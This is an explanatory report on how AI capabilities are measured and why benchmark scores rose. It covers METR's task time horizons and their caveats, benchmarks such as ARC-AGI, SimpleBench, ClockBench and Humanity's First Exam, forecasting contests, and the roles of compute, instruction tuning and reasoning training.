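In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. First place in an open contest depends partly on luck and on how many systems enter, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison of average scores.

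Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compared professional forecasters with bots. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but in spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

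If these points follow Metaculus's usual logarithmic rule, the lead on a question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more, for example 50.1% instead of 50%.

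This comparison uses combined forecasts for both the professionals and the bots, so the two scores are the same kind of statistic. But combining forecasts may help people and bots by different amounts, so a tie between the teams doesn't show whether the best single bot forecasts as well as a typical professional working alone.

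## Measuring ability by how long a task takes people

The share of tasks a model solves depends on how hard the tasks are, so scores from different tests are difficult to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

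*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions has 66 one-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them, rated at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does it. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

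### From human timings to a horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30 minutes and 2 hours give a length of 1 hour. If there are no usable times, an expert or researcher estimates the length.
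2. A model running in a scaffold attempts each task, typically six to eight times. A program scores the attempts, and METR counts each as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80%.

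The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. If t is the human time, it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a dozen crossword tasks, for example, don't dominate the result.

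Suppose a model has these results:

| Human time | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits them almost exactly. At 1 hour, for example, it gives 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks was two hours long. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

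h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% is 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes. Real results are scattered around the curve, and METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

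A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained. METR suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

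The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

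### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and revised the estimates for recent models. The table combines the revised estimates with the original figure for GPT-2 and later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
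| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew by a factor of at least 28,800 from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, which is nearly 15 doublings in a little over seven years. It doubled every six months on average, but growth has been faster recently. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. With the larger set of tasks, METR found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

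The latest intervals are wide because the models succeeded at almost all the tasks. The fit depends on failures on long tasks to show where a model's success rate falls, and only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had already written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 literally, but she did take it as evidence of fast progress. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

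METR had known for some time that it needed longer tasks, because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws on The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

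A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) means roughly tenfold growth a year. It falls between METR's earlier figures of 131 and 89 days, so it looks like a continuation of the recent trend rather than a new acceleration. The two headline results are also consistent with each other. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, growth at this rate would reach a 40-hour working week in just under five months, before METR's November update. This check is rough because the 16-hour starting figure is so uncertain.

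### Whose time METR measured

The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to the code they worked on, which makes a large difference to how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from METR's own software to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

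The models' success rates on these issues matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If contractors' and maintainers' times differed by the same ratio on longer tasks, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the code. A few issues are too little evidence for a conversion rate, but they support METR's advice to picture a new hire or a freelancer doing the task.

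Pay affected the timings too. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which gave them a reason to abandon a task that was going badly. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as the models', the result was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low and not directly comparable with the models' horizons. It is therefore not a reliable guide to when models overtook programmers.

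Because METR counts only successful attempts, it leaves out many of the people who found a task hard. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### How much rests on estimates

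According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate of their length. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

According to a research note from METR, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates probably include many whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, according to the note, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

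The rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

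An error would change the doubling time substantially only if it grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. Their speed would make long tasks look too short, so the measured trend would be too slow.

### The 50% line and the shape of the curve

Using a 50% success threshold makes the models sound more useful than they are, because few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR replies that the choice of threshold hardly affects the trend. The doubling time was 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

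METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. In the worked example above, the 99% horizon would be 2 hours × 1/99, or 73 seconds. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, though it hasn't measured them.

For Opus 4.6 the gap between the two standard horizons was wider, at 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, although models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a METR research note, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly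 better, and raised the 80% horizon to over 2 hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes mostly stay within the published intervals, and the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, according to the note. Excluding the minority of tasks that are public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model did so well on the five RE-Bench tasks in the current set.

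Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question a basic assumption behind METR's curve, which is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship instead, they found that difficulty for models barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

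Models crossed this flat stretch in the two years between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in early 2025. Some of the growth in that period may reflect the choice of scale more than a gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in the estimates, and their finding doesn't explain the growth since then, because the relationship is close to linear above 30 minutes.

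### Tasks cleaner than real work

A program can score every task in the original set, so the set excludes much of what professionals do. Kwa and colleagues list other differences from ordinary work: the tasks involve no coworkers or competitors, little changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

To see how much messiness matters, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of it, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy problems. The evidence is weaker for work that a program can't score, because even the messiest tasks in the comparison were scored automatically. In later work, METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge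 the result as a whole.

METR tested this directly in its November update, using tasks that call for judgement and are relevant to automating AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) two weeks earlier. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

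According to the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the best designs were almost good enough for METR to use. Either way, models have improved at this task but are much less impressive at it than at week-long programming tasks. Two ratings a year apart can't establish a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

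OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures from everyday internal use with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

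The long horizons in these ratios are projections from a separate index that combines many benchmarks, not METR measurements, and METR warns against treating a horizon as a measure of ordinary work. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible. If a tenth of them were, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which in the worked example would halve the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 15. But the gap is a factor of 33, so unless impossible tasks were much more common than that, most of it must come from the messier work, the missing context or the extrapolation.

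## Tests that people find easy and models find hard

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but it came last on a test of reading clocks, according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's survey. Almost anyone with the programming skills for those tasks can also read a clock. Researchers call this unevenness in a model's abilities a "jagged frontier".

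People and models find different tests hard, probably because they learn differently. People practise seeing and handling objects from infancy, but few study chemistry for years. A model learns chemistry from many textbooks and papers, and developers can train it further on problems with checkable answers. Hardly any text explains how to see which way an hour hand points, because readers can already do it.

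*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of people and 18 models on several types of short task. People were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on visual tasks (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the task types can be compared, not the percentages. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, which is one reason a single scale of ability fits people and models poorly.

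### ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle has a different rule for changing a coloured grid, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the change, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The usual human figure for the first version, ARC-AGI-1, is 98%. Models made little progress on that version until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the "100%" for ARC-AGI-2 instead means that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each task. This score combines different people's results, and the post's author knew of no individual who had solved all 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

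*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a moderate score on these puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge or a large model.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Players have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It reports that people can solve 100% of the games, though a typical player does not necessarily solve them all.

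GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These figures exaggerate the failure, because the score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the launch rules, a model that completed a level in 100 actions when the human baseline was 10 scored (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The baseline was also the second-best human result, and ARC Prize acknowledged in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this result depended partly on lucky early choices. The foundation now uses the median among players who completed the level.

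Memory was another problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official scaffold.

ARC Prize now reports two scores, one for each of two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

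| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the scaffold. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models because all of them run under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems at least as fair, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, against 35.2% without it, which suggests its main difficulty was losing track of what it had worked out. With the adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median player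 on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions in plain text about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. In one published question, someone drops ice cubes into a pan over several minutes while frying an egg in it. The question gives enough numbers to work out how many cubes went in, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they have melted. A solver who does the arithmetic but overlooks the heat of the pan will get it wrong.

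The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and guessing would earn about 17% because each question has six options. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still describes people as ahead of every model. But Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software vendor's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

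These leads over people are too small to be meaningful. The human score comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. The models' scores are about as uncertain, so a lead of 2.9 points could be due to chance. The nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and a different nine could easily have scored several points higher or lower.

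### ClockBench

Alek Safar built ClockBench from 180 drawings of analogue clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored faces or busy backgrounds. The first of four questions about each clock is whether it shows a possible time and, if so, what time. A clock with its minute hand on the 6 and its hour hand exactly on the 3 is impossible, because the hour hand should be between two numbers at half past. The other three questions involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand through an angle and converting to another time zone.

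When the test appeared in September 2025, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. Stanford HAI's survey in spring 2026 reported 50.6% for GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the most recent figures, 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7% for people in September. The 24-point gap is far larger than sampling error on 180 clocks. The gap may be smaller for OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

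The short hour hand causes many of the models' errors. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but their accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short and they have to imagine the rest of the line. This would fit the median errors at launch, which were three minutes for people and one hour for the best model. Reading the hour hand one number off would produce an error of about an hour.

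Training images may partly explain why models struggle to read clocks. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10, the time watches nearly always show in advertisements. The experiment tested drawing rather than reading, but it suggests that training images show some hand positions much more often than others.

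More reasoning didn't help early models. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. The standard version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, and the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4%. Longer reasoning can't produce the right time if it starts from a misread hour hand.

### Humanity's First Exam

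Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models do elementary tasks. Its 544 questions cover 20 skills, such as counting objects, following the direction of an arrow, reordering letters and noticing a false premise. In one question, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four. One is the original and the other three are close variants, with different names, for example, or a different layout. To build the set, Kelly and colleagues:

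1. wrote original questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts;
2. wrote variants, again keeping only those that some model failed;
3. gave each original question to four people, who worked without a calculator or the web, and removed the family if fewer than three of them solved it;
4. removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong answers, and cut each remaining family to four questions.

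They then ran each of the 18 models six times on every question. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the six attempts at a question were correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all correct is

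C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One mistake in six attempts lowers this to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the four questions' results, so a single mistake in 24 attempts costs a model two-thirds of the credit for the family.

By this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions, because with random mistakes a model with the group's single-attempt average of 96.9% would have scored only about 60% (0.969¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, for example, were nearly all on questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right. That inconsistency matters more in long tasks with many steps.

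Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Questions with an image made up 58% of the total, so each drew, on average, about twice as many wrong answers as a text-only question. Extra reasoning helped much less with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks and by 3.1 points on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that had changed.

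People scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions, below the top models' 96% to 98%, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people found hardest. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the exam doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at these tasks. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions, the chance of getting all four right with one attempt at each would be 0.908⁴, or 68%. People's mistakes are surely not independent, but there is no basis for assuming they would beat 86%.

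As with Humanity's Last Exam, at least one model had already failed each question, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after question collection ended.

### Missing ability or closing gaps

One interpretation of these failures is that models lack something general that people have. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* made a version of this argument in June 2026, suggesting that general intelligence may still be far away if models improve greatly at mathematics and programming but only a little at understanding images. The newsletter found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image problems that the previous year's models could not, but judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's.

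The competing interpretation is that the failures reflect separate gaps in ability, mostly visual, and that each gap closes within a year or two.

| Test | Human figure | Early model score | Latest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | "100%" (committee) | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | "100%" (every game solvable) | 0.43% (spring 2026) | 81.2% standard; 100% with adapter |
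| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% (2024) | 86.6% (September 2026) |
| ClockBench | 90.7% | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) |

Models took about two years to match people on SimpleBench and about six months to pass the median player's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3. They have been slowest to approach the human score on ClockBench, but the best result rose by 16 points between March and September 2026. At that rate models would match people around June 2027, 21 months after the test appeared. Andon Labs reports in *Blueprint-Bench 2* that Gemini 4 Carbon has already tied the human score of 0.586 on that benchmark, which involves drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Models' errors on Humanity's First Exam can fairly be called mostly visual, but SimpleBench contains no images, and much of the trouble on ARC-AGI-3 was with memory.

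Fast improvement alone doesn't settle the matter, because a test gives developers a target. Illingworth argues that the gap in clock reading narrowed once someone had made it a benchmark, since anyone can generate unlimited labelled clock faces. Published benchmarks don't explain all of the improvement, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also improved quickly on Humanity's First Exam before its publication on 24 November. The developers could not have trained on its questions, although they knew that models were bad at counting objects and reading pictures. Claude Fable's reliability score on visual tasks rose from 30.5% for version 5.1, released in September, to 62.4% for version 5.2, released in November. OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

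The case that models lack a general ability rests more on their low scores when a new kind of test first appears. Models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and they scored under 1% on the new test. Small changes to a question can also still greatly affect results. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that models have the ability but use it unreliably. A sceptic could answer that the ability was never general if it disappears when the layout changes. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but considered how robust it is to be the key unknown.

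The closing-gaps account fits the speed of progress better. Test builders will keep finding new failures under either account, because they search for them and discard the questions that models answer correctly. A test built in the same way from human mistakes would make people look deficient too. For example, when Kelly and colleagues asked people about an event that never happened, three of four named a real treaty.

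## Why the scores rose

Part of the rise in scores came from better models, and part from giving models more time, tools and attempts on each question. Many comparisons of old and new scores don't separate the two effects.

### More computation and data

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations needed to adjust a model's parameters. For most language models it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

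where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment backed by 30 countries, finds that training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold.

Scores rise with training computation. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* shows that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations do no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in computation, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, would add about 8 points a year. The best score rose by about 50 points between November 2023 and December 2024. Larger training runs can therefore explain only a small part of that rise, especially since the 12-point figure probably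 includes some benefit from better methods in newer models.

Scores also depend on how developers divide the computation between parameters and text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times as much text. By the formula above, training the two models took the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

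### Instructions and human preferences

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions. To make it answer, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. People then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with a high reward more probable. The reward is the predicted preference.

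This training made chatbots far easier to use but barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before training on human preferences and 74.0% after it. Some individual scores changed more, with one chemistry olympiad score rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and the SAT mathematics score falling from 91.4% to 86.2%. Training on instructions seems to have helped Google's PaLM more. The original model scored 69.3% on MMLU, and Flan-PaLM, the version trained on instructions, scored 75.2%. Differences in how Google ran the test may account for some of that gain.

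### Writing out the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that including solved problems with their steps written out in the prompt raised scores without further training. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model whose prompt contained only questions and final answers gave the total as 27. When the prompt included a solved problem with its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Eight such solved problems raised PaLM's score on the GSM8K word problems from about 18% to 57%.

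The likely reason is that a model's next token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use an intermediate result in the next step once it has written it down. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, to see whether the extra computation alone was enough. They also had it give its reasoning after the answer, to see whether the examples only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. Neither version did noticeably better than ordinary prompting.

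Writing out reasoning steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly, which may be why writing out steps had lowered accuracy on MATH in 2021.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models learn to produce useful steps without examples in the prompt. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers:

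1. The model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key or, for code, runs a set of tests.
3. Training makes the successful solutions more probable.

No one has to write out or grade the steps, so developers can repeat this process on a very large number of problems.

According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, o1-preview outscored GPT-4o by 43 points on the 2024 AIME and by 22 points on GPQA Diamond. The full o1 scored 74% on the AIME, compared with GPT-4o's 12%. During 2025, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that such gains came largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training computation than its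 predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more initial training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training computation to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to find the computation that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times what GPT-4o used. Across three science and mathematics tests, the gain was typically around tenfold, but individual estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times.

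Mathematics and programming benefited most because a program can check the results quickly. No program can reliably tell whether a short story is good. Human graders are slow, and a model used as a grader may reward the wrong qualities. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on a test of creative writing. Reasoning also helped little on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Those answers are easy to check, so ease of checking is only part of the explanation. Developers have also worked especially hard on mathematics, and weak image understanding may limit scores on GeoBench.

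If this account is right, progress should be slower on work that is hard to check, unless skills learned on checkable problems carry over or developers find reliable ways to grade other work. METR's findings of November 2026 fit this prediction, since models did much better at long programming tasks than at designing evaluations. But some skills carry over. Reasoning models improved by more than five points on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, though benchmarks mostly consist of checkable tasks. OpenAI also used new training techniques for hard-to-verify answers in its work on the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

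### More computation per question

Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the benefit of the training from that of the extra length. The analysis compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its starting point. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and estimated what it would score if its answers were as long as the older model's.

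| Test | Total gain (points) | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Epoch AI had compared the same two models and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer output. But it assumed that the newer model wrote no more than the older one when extended reasoning was switched off, when in fact it wrote two to three times as many tokens. Ord's method corrects for this but still understates the effect of training, because training taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. The older model might have gained little from being allowed that many.

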